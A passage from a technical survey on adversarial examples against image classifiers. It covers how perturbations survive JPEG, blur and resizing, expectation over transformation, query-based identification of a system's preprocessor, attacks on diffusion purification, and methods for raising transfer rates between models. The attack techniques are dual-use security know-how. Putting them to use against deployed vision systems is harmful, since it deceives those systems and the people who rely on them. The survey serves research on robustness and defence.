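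Changes in brightness and contrast have little effect on most adversarial examples. Raising the brightness adds the same number to x and x', so the difference between them stays the same unless values hit the top of the range. Changing the contrast multiplies both the picture and the perturbation. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues found that these changes destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples from FGSM and the basic iterative method, and fewer than 20% of those from the least-likely-class version. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the examples from iterated attacks. FGSM's examples were the most durable of the three, probably because its single step moves nearly every value by the full budget.

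An adversarial example's distance from the decision boundary also affects whether it survives preprocessing. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) compared attacks that only query the model, using pictures of cats altered to be classified as dogs. SimBA, which tries one small change at a time and keeps those that help, produced very few examples that still worked after JPEG compression. SimBA-DCT did equally badly, although it alters images with wave patterns, usually coarse ones, which JPEG should preserve. Perhaps both attacks stop too soon after the class changes, as DeepFool does. The Square Attack and ECLIPSE did much better. However, the paper counts an example as surviving only if the model's confidence drops by less than 0.05, so a cat whose "dog" score fell from 99% to 90% would count as a failure even though it still fools the model.

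### Why a rate needs a stated strength

DEEPSEC tests mild blur, with a radius of 0.5, and mild compression, at 90% quality. If the blur's weights follow a Gaussian curve sampled at whole pixels, a standard deviation of 0.5 keeps about 57% of the contrast in the finest stripes and 79% in stripes that repeat every four pixels. A standard deviation of 1 keeps 1% and 29%. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) tests a wider range, with blurs of 0.5, 1 and 2, JPEG qualities of 90, 75 and 50, and bit depths from 7 down to 3. An attack that survives DEEPSEC's settings could fail at the strongest blur, the lowest JPEG quality or the lowest bit depth.

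An attack's success rate can fall steeply as JPEG compression increases. *DRIFT* (2026) places an adversarial patch in the scene to attack models that control a robot from camera pictures. On two of its four sets of simulated tasks, the attack succeeded 75–100% of the time at JPEG quality 75 or above. At a quality of about 50–60, it succeeded only 0–12% of the time on those two sets and one other. A test at a single quality level, such as 90 or 50, would have missed this drop.

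*MissClick* (2026), an attack on models that decide where to click on a screenshot, did poorly under moderate preprocessing. On one model, either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a blur with a standard deviation of 1 cut its untargeted success from about 75% to below 21%, and its targeted success to below 5%. JPEG reduced that model's clean accuracy much less, from 84.2% to 79.3%.

Attack success doesn't always fall as compression gets heavier. *TIGA* (2026) compares attacks that make a detector classify AI-generated pictures as real. Under JPEG, the older attacks did worst at qualities between 30 and 75 and better at heavier compression, probably because very heavy compression fooled the detector by itself. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found something similar. JPEG at quality 90 slightly improved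 the detectors' performance under attack, but heavier compression harmed the detectors more than it harmed the attacks.

With TIGA's own attack, 97.3% of the pictures were still classified as real even at compression quality 10, and 73.7% under a blur of radius 3. At quality 30, the figure was 29.4% for PGD and 2.4% for SimBA. TIGA changes the picture's content while a generator is producing it, which leaves less fine noise to remove. But the percentages cover all the altered pictures, including any that hadn't fooled the detector beforehand, and they include tests on detectors other than the one the pictures were made against. They therefore combine survival with transfer, and the quality 10 figures in particular need a comparison with unattacked pictures.

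For a printed picture, the strength of the transformation may be measured by the camera's distance. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* treats each distance as a separate transformation with its own destruction rate, and reports that changing the distance severely disrupts most attacks.

### Optimising over a distribution of transformations

All of this assumes that the attacker computed x' without regard to T. Athalye and colleagues had the attacker choose a whole distribution of transformations in advance and search for a picture that works on average over it. They call this expectation over transformation (EOT). For a target class t, the attacker maximises

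E_T [ log p_t(T(x')) − λ · ‖LAB(T(x')) − LAB(T(x))‖₂ ]

where E_T is the average over random draws of T. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about them. The distance is between the transformed pictures, since those are what the classifier receives.

The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so at each step they draw several transformations, compute the gradient through each one and take the mean. Changes that help under one rotation but hurt under another mostly cancel out, so the perturbation builds up from changes that help under nearly all the transformations.

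For a single known blur on the ring of four pixels, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the input as the gradient at the blurred picture, blurred again. The second blur removes any (1, −1, 1, −1) component, so an attacker who follows the gradient itself adds none of this pattern, which the blur would erase anyway. Taking the sign of each entry, as FGSM does, can reintroduce a little of it.

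Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random target classes. Their distribution of transformations combined rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and Gaussian noise. They then applied 1,000 fresh random transformations to each altered picture, and the network gave the target class 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, where the attack altered the texture instead of a flat picture, the average was 83.4%, though a few objects did far worse than the rest. These averages include every example, even any that failed before transformation, so they are stricter than survival rates.

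Adversarial examples need larger perturbations to survive preprocessing. Athalye and colleagues report that withstanding rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than withstanding rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and that three-dimensional objects generally need larger perturbations still. Preprocessing-robustness therefore trades off against imperceptibility.

An attacker doesn't always have to guess the exact transformation. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested an attack that averages gradients over Gaussian noise only, and its examples survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than those from standard attacks. But the examples were made on one network and tested on another, so some of the benefit may come from better transferability.

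JPEG compression includes a rounding step whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so attackers replace rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or ignore it on the backward pass. In *DRIFT*, including JPEG in the attack's PGD loop raised the success rate at quality 50 from 2% to 28.7%. That is still well below the attack's success rate without compression, so accounting for a strong transformation doesn't always undo its effect.

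### When the attacker can find out the preprocessor

An attacker who can only send pictures and read off labels faces a different problem. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied attacks that start from a misclassified picture and move along the decision boundary towards the original, using thousands of queries. Since such an attack queries the whole system, its final picture has already passed through the preprocessor. A preprocessor that gets in the way therefore shows up as a larger perturbation instead of a lower survival rate. For one such attack, HopSkipJump, in its untargeted form against a ResNet-18 network, the average L₂ sizes were:

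| Preprocessor | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reduction to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Simple arithmetic explains some of these increases. If an attacker unaware of the preprocessing spreads the change evenly over a 256 by 256 pixel image, a crop to 224 by 224 removes the part on the border. The L₂ size then rises by a factor of 256/224, or 1.14, and Sitawarin and colleagues found increases close to that. The same reasoning gives 1,024/224, or 4.57, for nearest-neighbour resizing, and the measured ratio is 16.5/3.6, or 4.58. In both cases, almost all of the increase comes from changing pixels that the preprocessing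 discards.

It also means that the sevenfold increase for bilinear resizing is less visible than it sounds. A 1,024 by 1,024 picture has about 21 times as many values as a 224 by 224 picture, and the typical change per value grows only by a factor of about 1.5.

An informed attacker avoids the waste. Resizing is a linear map, xₘ = M·xₒ, from the original picture xₒ to the model's smaller input xₘ. The attacker shrinks the picture first, runs the ordinary attack at the small size to get xₘ', and then looks for the smallest change to the full-size picture that shrinks to exactly that result. There is a formula for it:

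xₒ' = xₒ + M⁺ · (xₘ' − xₘ)

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. With nearest-neighbour resizing, this alters only the pixels that the resizing keeps. Rounding and JPEG have no such formula, so for those the attacker passes each trial picture through the preprocessor before sending it, which biases the search towards changes that get through.

Informed attacks are as effective as attacks on the model alone when the preprocessor is cropping or nearest-neighbour resizing, and less effective when it is bilinear resizing. With neural compression, even the informed attacker needs a perturbation more than four times as large as with no preprocessor, so Sitawarin and colleagues' claim that informed attacks recover the same efficacy doesn't hold there.

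JPEG has the opposite effect. The informed attacker needs only 1.5, less than half of what the network without preprocessing requires, so a system that compresses its input can be easier to fool than one that doesn't. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports a related effect when the attacker starts from a picture that is already compressed. Under PGD, a ResNet-50 network kept 9.67% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 0.98% on compressed ones. Compression alone lowered its accuracy from 80.10% to 66.29%, which is too little to explain the tenfold drop. The order of compression and attack evidently matters, and this experiment doesn't measure whether attacks survive preprocessing, because nothing transforms the picture after the attack.

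An attacker can identify the preprocessor with fairly few queries. The attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two pictures that get different labels although they differ by only 1/255 in a single pixel. Almost any further disturbance will change at least one of the labels. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and alters both pictures in ways that the guessed preprocessor would erase. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right. Against models hosted on Hugging Face, a public repository, this took an average of 52 queries for a crop, 70 for JPEG and 632 for a resize to any size between 200 and 800 pixels. Testing only common sizes reduced the average for a resize to about 49. The method relies on the system processing the same picture the same way every time, so a preprocessor that adds random noise would make identification much harder.

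### The victim's own resize and crop

Many classifiers resize and crop every input, but papers on transfer have often left this step out. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, introduce TA-Bench, a benchmark that includes it. For a ResNet-50 victim, this means resizing the image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropping the central 224 by 224. They made I-FGSM examples on a ResNet-50 source, with a budget of 8/255, from ImageNet images that all the victims classified correctly. They then compared the victims with and without their usual preprocessing.

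The victims' average accuracy on the same adversarial examples rose from 86.16% to 87.79% with preprocessing, so the attack's success rate fell by about an eighth, from 13.84% to 12.21%. Some of this drop may not come from damage to the perturbation, because a network that normally gets resized and cropped pictures may make more mistakes on unprocessed ones. Still, the drop is small compared with the effect of moderate JPEG compression on *MissClick*. Li and colleagues saw similar losses with other source models and attacks. They recommend that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's preprocessing resize each picture to the source model's default size without cropping it.

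### Purification

Blur and JPEG compression remove some kinds of detail from any picture, attacked or not. Purification generates a new version of the input with a model trained on natural pictures. In DiffPure, the best-known scheme, the defender adds random noise to each picture and then runs a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps. The defender then passes only the resulting picture to the classifier.

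Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion purification moves the altered picture further from the original, which contradicts the natural explanation that it works by moving the picture back. On CIFAR-10 with PGD examples at 8/255, the average L₂ distance from the clean picture rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after, and SSIM fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same happened with ImageNet pictures, other attacks and random noise.

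They trace the defence's effect to two other causes. If the random numbers inside the diffusion model stay fixed, slightly different versions of a picture come out much closer together than they went in, with their average distance from the centre of the group falling from 1.00 to 0.24. The whole group moves away from the original picture, but the difference the attacker introduced shrinks to about a quarter of its size. If the random numbers change from run to run, the outputs of even a single picture scatter widely, and the attacker's gradients point in poor directions.

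Estimates of how well purification protects a classifier have fallen as the attacks have improved. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under attack, so a lower figure means more successful attacks:

- 70.64%, in the original DiffPure paper, with approximate gradients.
- 46.84%, in a later evaluation with full gradients averaged over random draws.
- 16.8%, in another evaluation that controls the randomness.

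Du, Hill and Cai (2026) confirm the middle figure in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. An exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate calculations takes too much memory, so they store only the picture at each step and recompute the rest when needed. With an attack budget of 8/255, accuracy was 45.69% when the defender purified each picture once, and 42.75% when the defender averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications. Accuracy was lower with a second type of diffusion model, at 40.20% and 35.29%.

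Averaging doesn't always lower accuracy under attack. When Du and colleagues ran the same test on a weaker attack with a surrogate loss, going from 1 purification to 50 raised accuracy from 55.49% to 61.57%. A single random purification can make a usually successful attack fail or a usually unsuccessful one succeed. It can also make the classifier mislabel an unaltered image, since accuracy on clean images was 89.00% with one purification and 93.33% with 50. Counting an attack as successful as soon as one purification leads to a wrong label therefore overstates the attack's strength.

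The 16.8% figure helps show how much protection the diffusion model gives by itself, but a real attacker usually can't know the random numbers in advance. A website that draws new random numbers for every upload would do better than 16.8%, although an attacker who can upload the same picture repeatedly gets a new draw each time.

These experiments also take a lot of computation, which limits how many pictures they cover. *Keep It Real* (2025) used about 2,000 GPU hours to run one attack against a diffusion purifier on 100 pictures. A second attack, on 64 pictures, took two days on two high-end GPUs.

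### Routine preprocessing and deliberate defences

Ling and colleagues distinguish the "robustness" of adversarial examples to routine transformations from their "resilience" to defences designed to stop them. Under that distinction, purification would fall outside preprocessing-robustness. But the same transformation can be either routine or a defence. A website compresses pictures to save storage, while *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* uses JPEG, blur and resizing as defences. The same compression at the same quality gives the same f(T(x')) in both cases, so the survival rate does not depend on why the image was compressed.

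The purpose of preprocessing affects how strong it is likely to be. A website that wants its pictures to look good won't compress them to quality 10, but a defender might accept more damage or add randomness that no visitor would want. This is a good reason to report routine and defensive settings separately, but purification still fits the definition of T.

The attacker's knowledge is more important. If the attacker made x' on the bare classifier f, the result after purification is a survival rate. DEEPSEC's resilience scores are survival rates because, as Carlini objected, they come from attacks on undefended models. If the attacker computed gradients through the purifier, the source model is the purifier and classifier combined, and the result is a misclassification rate against that combination. The accuracies of 43–47% for diffusion purification come from this second kind of attack.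 Ordinary PGD examples, made without knowledge of the purifier, would probably survive it much less often than those figures suggest.

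## Transferability: fooling a model the attack was not made for

So far, the attacker has computed the adversarial example on the same network that classifies it, with at most a transformation or a purifier in front of that network. An attacker without access to the victim network has to compute the example on another network and hope that it fools the victim too.

### A relation between an attack, a source and a victim

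An attack's transfer rate depends on the source model f, the victim model g, the pictures, the perturbation budget and the attacker's goal. For example, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the source model for BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture before computing each gradient. The untargeted version fooled VGG-16, which is also a convolutional network, on 96.8% of pictures. It fooled a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, on 54.3%. When the attack had to make the victim predict a class chosen in advance, the rates fell to 27.2% for VGG-16 and 4.4% for ViT, even though this targeted version ran for 300 steps instead of 10.

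A perturbation can make two models misclassify the same picture but assign it to different wrong classes. With a thousand classes there are many possible wrong answers, so an attack can transfer well as an untargeted attack but hardly at all as a targeted one.

Papers also define success on a single picture differently. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2023) counts a transfer as successful only if both models classify the original correctly and misclassify the altered version. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) defines transferability as the victim model's loss on the altered input, which can rise even when the predicted class stays the same.

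The source and the victim can differ in several ways:

- In transfer across architectures, the two networks have different designs but usually the same training data, as with ResNet-50 and ViT.
- In transfer across training data, the attacker trains the source on other examples. Demontis and colleagues trained source and victim on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten eights and nines, and the attacks still transferred. They transferred about as well when the source had only a fifth of its data.
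- In transfer across tasks, the victim does a different job, for example finding objects in a picture instead of naming the whole picture. "Wrong" then needs a new definition, because an object detector returns boxes as well as classes.

Most published transfer rates are measured between models that have different architectures but the same training data. These rates may overstate how often an attack would succeed for an attacker who knows little about the victim's data.

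### How far the gradients align

Demontis and colleagues derive a simple account of transfer from the gradients of the two models. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss is approximately

J_g(x + δ, y) ≈ J_g(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ_g(x, y)

The attacker doesn't know the victim's gradient, so they choose the δ that most increases the source's loss. Under an L₂ budget of ε, that δ points along the source's gradient and has length ε. Substituting it into the formula gives

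Rise in J_g ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓJ_g‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the victim would achieve a rise of ε · ‖∇ₓJ_g‖₂, so the cosine is the fraction of that rise that transfers. The size of the victim's gradient matters too, whatever source the attacker uses.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the source's gradient. Suppose a picture has only three values, the source's gradient is (1, −0.2, 0.5) and the victim's is (0.4, 0.6, 0.5). The attacker takes the step ε(1, −1, 1), which raises the source's loss by (1 + 0.2 + 0.5)ε = 1.7ε but the victim's by only (0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5)ε = 0.3ε. The step ε(1, 1, 1) would have raised the victim's loss by 1.5ε, so the attack achieves a fifth of the possible increase.

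The two gradients differ in sign only at the middle value. The source is barely sensitive to that value, but the sign function still gives it a full step, and the victim is more sensitive to it than to either of the others. An L₂ attack would change it much less. The cosine between the gradients is 0.53, so the L₂ attack would achieve about 53% of the possible rise.

The same example shows that transfer need not be symmetric. If the attacker computes the step on the second model instead, the step is ε(1, 1, 1), which raises the first model's loss by 1.3ε out of a possible 1.7ε. The L∞ attack therefore achieves 76% of the possible rise from the second model to the first and 20% from the first to the second, although the cosine is the same both ways.

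The approximation is good for small steps or for models that are close to linear, but a budget of 16/255 may be too large for it to hold on a deep network. A higher loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction, since a victim model that gave the true class a very high probability before the attack may still predict it.

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on small classifiers, including linear models, support vector machines and neural networks with two layers of 50 units. On the handwritten digits, they divided the victim's error under the transferred attack by its error under an attack made directly on it. This ratio rose with the cosine, and the correlation was statistically significant. An attacker can't measure the cosine without the victim's gradient, though, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for planning an attack.

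How an attack spreads its changes over the features can matter as much as the choice of source model. Attacks on the digits transferred easily to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. In one tree, a brightness above 0.002 in a single pixel was enough for the answer "eight", and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L₂ attack changes nearly every pixel, so it probably crosses such a threshold in most of the trees. When Demontis and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors by adding at most 30 features to each app, random forests were much harder to fool.

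### Features that several models learn

Gradients of separately trained networks would not align by chance, because the cosine between two random directions in a picture with 150,528 values is typically within 0.003 of zero. The data is the most likely reason the networks are sensitive to the same changes.

A non-robust feature is a pattern, such as a faint texture, that helps predict the class but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Networks trained on similar pictures may learn many of the same non-robust features, so an attack that reverses one on the source would also reverse it on the victim. The experiment with separate sets of digits fits this explanation, because the source and the victim shared no training pictures but could still have learned the same patterns.

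In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019) prove that adversarial directions can transfer for linear classifiers and for two-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. These models are far simpler than ResNet-50.

Shared features should make attacks transfer most easily between similar designs. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) attacked a standard DenseNet121 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on larger networks. Accuracy fell from 74.80% to 8.45% for DenseNet201, which is from the same family, but only from 83.80% to 53.05% for a vision transformer. This fits the shared-features explanation but doesn't prove it, because similar designs could also produce similar gradients for reasons unrelated to features in the data.

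### Over-fitting to the source

Even when two models share many weaknesses, an attack may exploit the ones they don't share. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the iterated attack I-FGSM fooled its source model, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of pictures, compared with 49.2% for the one-step FGSM. But on the victim, VGG-16, I-FGSM succeeded on only 36.5% of pictures, compared with 54.6% for FGSM.

I-FGSM recomputes the gradient after every short step, so it can follow small bumps in the source's loss that another network doesn't have. This resembles over-fitting, where a model fits random details in its training data and does worse on new data. FGSM uses the gradient only once, at the original picture, and keeps more of the general direction.

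Demontis and colleagues trained the same kind of source on ten different training sets and measured a related quantity, the variance of its loss at a given input. Sources with high variance transferred worse, presumably because their bumps come from the particular training set. Strongly regularised sources, which training keeps simple, had lower variance and transferred better on average.

### Smooth source models

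A model is smooth if its gradient changes little between nearby points. Suppose the source's loss has a slope of 1 in some direction and a curvature of −50. The slope reaches zero after a distance of 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness steps, and moving further in that direction starts to lower the loss again. With a curvature of −5, the slope is still 0.69 after 16 brightness steps, so the original gradient stays useful across the whole budget.

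Zhang and colleagues measure a model's smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input), averaged over pictures. A lower value means a smoother model. They also derive a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises as the source model gets smoother and as the two models' gradients become more similar, and it falls if either model makes many errors on clean pictures.

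Adversarial training is one way to get a smoother model. At each training step, the defender makes adversarial examples against the current network and trains it to classify them correctly. The loss it minimises is

J(x, y) + [ max J(x + δ, y) − J(x, y) ], with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

If x is near a minimum of the loss, the term in brackets is about ½σε², where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Training therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the training budget.

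As Zhang and colleagues raised this training budget, the transfer rate rose and then fell. Curvature dropped quickly at small budgets and then levelled off, but the similarity between the source's gradients and the victims' kept falling. They conclude that a little adversarial training helps because the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, but more training eventually hurts because there is little smoothness left to gain. They suspect that similarity falls because adversarial examples differ from natural images, so the source in effect learns from different data than the victims.

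To check this, they trained sources on data altered in other ways, and compared them with sources smoothed by methods that leave the data alone. These are transfer rates to a VGG-16 victim on CIFAR-10 for PGD with a budget of 8/255:

| How the source was trained | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.4% | 32.7% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another), strong setting | 15.7% | 2.3% |
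| Label smoothing (never asks for full confidence), mild setting | 44.8% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.4% |
| Penalty on how fast the logits change with the input (JR) | 91.3% | 69.6% |
| Search for weights that tolerate small shifts (SAM) | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| SAM and JR together | 96.6% | 77.6% |

Label smoothing made the sources smoother, but they transferred much worse than standard ones, so smoothness alone doesn't ensure good transfer. SAM sources were less smooth than JR sources but transferred about as well, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to better-aligned gradients. These results qualify Demontis and colleagues' advice to prefer strongly regularised sources. Regularisation helps as long as it doesn't make the source's gradients less aligned with the victim's.

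### How attackers raise the transfer rate

Most methods for improving transfer try to remove whatever is peculiar to the source from the perturbation. The following rates come from Wang and colleagues, who used 1,000 pictures and an L∞ budget of 16/255. All the attacks are untargeted:

| Attack | What it adds to plain iteration | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | nothing | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
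| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | momentum, gradients from nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| MEF | search for a flat region of high loss | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| DIM | momentum, random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| OPS | combined transformations, random perturbations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| FIA | loss on internal features | 98.0% | 71.2% | 12.6% |
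| RPA | as FIA, with different masks | 95.1% | 85.8% | 35.9% |
| Ensemble | momentum, four source models | 99.4% | also a source | 32.2% |

The first column barely separates the attacks, while the rates on ViT run from 7.5% to 90.6%.

Momentum probably builds up the directions that follow the broad slope of the loss, which other networks are more likely to share, and cancels out those that come from small bumps in the source model's loss.

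VMI-FGSM also looks around the current point. It adds to the gradient a correction

V(x) = E[∇ₓ'J(x', y)] − ∇ₓJ(x, y)

where the average is over points x' within a set distance of x. The gradient at x cancels when the two are added, which leaves the average gradient of the neighbourhood. MEF goes further and searches for a region where the loss stays high even at the worst nearby point. The victim's loss will not peak in exactly the same place as the source's, so an example on a sharp peak may miss, while one on a broad plateau is more likely to work.

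Input augmentation transforms the picture before each gradient computation. If the picture is resized, for example, the network computes a slightly different function of the original, so the attacker is in effect attacking many related models. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over transformations in the same way, but they did so to make examples that survive those transformations, while input augmentation is used here to fool another network.

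Whether an augmentation helps depends on the victim. TIM, which blurs the gradient to imitate shifting the picture, has the same success rate as MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (57.9%). Its success rate is lower than MI-FGSM's on Swin, another transformer (19.0% versus 28.1%), but higher on a classifier behind the purifier DiffPure (32.3% versus 13.3%).

Feature-level losses replace the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the network's final output. FIA makes many copies of the picture with random parts masked, measures how sensitive the output is to each activation in a middle layer, and averages the results. It then alters the picture to suppress the activations that mattered most. The averaging is meant to favor features that belong to the object over those specific to the source model.

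FIA improves on MI-FGSM against VGG-16 but does slightly worse against ViT. RPA changes only how FIA masks the picture, using patches of several sizes, and reaches 35.9% on ViT, compared with 12.6% for FIA. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how well the attack identifies the features that other models use.

Using several source models averages out their peculiarities directly. In the three-value example, suppose the attacker adds a second source with the gradient (0.2, 0.8, 0.3). The average of the two gradients is (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), so the step becomes ε(1, 1, 1) and raises the victim's loss by the full 1.5ε. A second source would not have helped if its gradient also had the wrong sign for the middle value.

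The ensemble in the table used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as sources. It more than doubled MI-FGSM's rate on ViT. The attacker had full access to VGG-16, so the 100% rate on that network isn't evidence of transfer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods which adjust the weight of each source outperform plain averaging, but their results hardly support this. Only one of the four methods they cite had a higher mean success rate than plain averaging, at 67.1% against 66.8%.

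### When the source model is itself robust

An adversarially trained network relies less on non-robust features. If those features make attacks transfer, such a network should be a poor source of transferable attacks, at least against standard victims. The two largest recent comparisons disagree on whether it is.

Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, with a fast form of adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 2/255, and compared them with standard versions of the same architectures. To test transfer, they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as victims, each in both standard and adversarially trained versions.

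They attacked 2,000 ImageNet pictures, two per class, with a budget of 16/255. The attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), collects gradients along a path from a black image to the picture and combines them with momentum. The accuracies below are averages over 32 pairs of source and victim, and the last column is the fall as a share of the clean accuracy:

| Source | Victim | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative fall |
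|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |

Robust sources did better against both kinds of victim, by a very large margin for robust victims and a modest one for standard victims. Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.2%, but it is lower than the 26.6% partly because the robust victims had lower clean accuracy. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both cases, 51.2 and 51.7 percentage points.

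The advantage against standard victims also has exceptions, as the standard source did better in 5 of the 32 pairs. Three of those pairs were closely related models: DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, and a small and a larger vision transformer. An attacker who knows the victim's model family may therefore do better with a standard source from that family.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 models. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks built to withstand attacks. For each dataset they used three of these as sources: the least robust, the median and the most robust. The budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The victims' error rates, averaged over the nine attacks, were:

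| Victims | No attack | Undefended sources | Defended sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 20.70–28.21% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43–21.28% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 29.58–32.38% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75–32.72% |

Attacks made on defended source models do slightly more damage to defended victims than attacks made on undefended sources, but far less damage to undefended victims. Attacks made on defended sources still raise the error rate of undefended victims by more than that of defended victims.

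Earlier benchmarks tested only attacks made on undefended source models. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that this understates the expected damage by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. They treat the choice of models as a game in which the defender picks a defended or undefended victim model to keep errors low, and the attacker picks the attack and the source model to make them high.

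On CIFAR-10, the defender's best choice is always a defended victim. The best attack from an undefended source adds 4.61 percentage points to that victim's error, while the best from a defended source adds 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. Switching from the undefended to the defended source therefore raises the total error from 16.89% to 29.47%. On ImageNet, where the defender should use a defended victim about 88% of the time, the same switch raises the total error only from 32.01% to 36.23%. These increases don't apply to undefended victims, for which undefended sources already produce the most damaging attacks.

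An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim is defended has a difficult choice of source model. With the attack VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, an undefended source causes an error rate of 85.55% on undefended victims but 15.68% on defended ones, while a defended source causes 29.82% on undefended victims and 29.47% on defended ones. Telling the attacker which kind of victim to expect helps in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 percentage points, because a sensible defender uses a defended model most of the time anyway.

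The two studies agree about robust victims but not about standard ones, and the amount of adversarial training probably explains much of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their robust sources with a budget of 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, so those sources had little chance of withstanding the attack. Fenaux and colleagues attacked with the same budgets that RobustBench uses to score its models, so many of their defended sources could partly resist, and an attack that fails on its own source transfers poorly.

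Zhang and colleagues' results support this reading. Mildly robust sources made their standard victims easier to fool, while strongly robust sources made them harder to fool. The advantage also grew with the attack budget. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training of the source raised the transfer rate to VGG-16 from 11.2% to 14.7% at 4/255, and from 61.7% to 96.5% at 16/255. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, adversarial training lowered the rate to DenseNet121 from 70.7% to 65.3%.

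Results for LGV, one of the attacks in the larger study, support the same conclusion. LGV keeps training the source model at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting series of models. From the most robust CIFAR-10 source, it still caused a 95.48% error rate on undefended victims, while no other attack from that source exceeded 33%. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training reduces the source's robustness.

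They found no clear link between how robust a defended source was and how well its examples transferred to defended victims. They tested ten sources, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking, and the correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. A test of only ten sources could easily miss a moderate link.

Shared non-robust features could explain the results of both studies if the perturbation budget matters. A small perturbation can reverse faint textures, which standard networks use and robust ones mostly ignore, so a standard source would work better against standard victims and a robust source against robust ones. A perturbation of 16/255 may be large enough to disturb coarser features that both kinds of network use. Awad and colleagues offer some evidence for these coarser features. In a photograph of an ostrich, the pixels that most influenced a robust DenseNet121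 lay on the head, body and legs, while the standard version depended more on feather texture and patches of background. This is only one image, and none of these studies varied the training budget, the attack budget and the kind of victim together.

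## How comparative studies measure transferability

Three research groups have run a plain iterated gradient attack on ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and tested the altered images on a vision transformer. Zhao and colleagues report a transfer rate of 21.2%, Wang and colleagues 7.5%, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, 3.0%. The attack is almost identical in all three studies, so the sevenfold difference must come from other choices, such as which images the researchers kept, how long the attack ran and which version of the transformer they used. Such choices can also change which attack transfers best.

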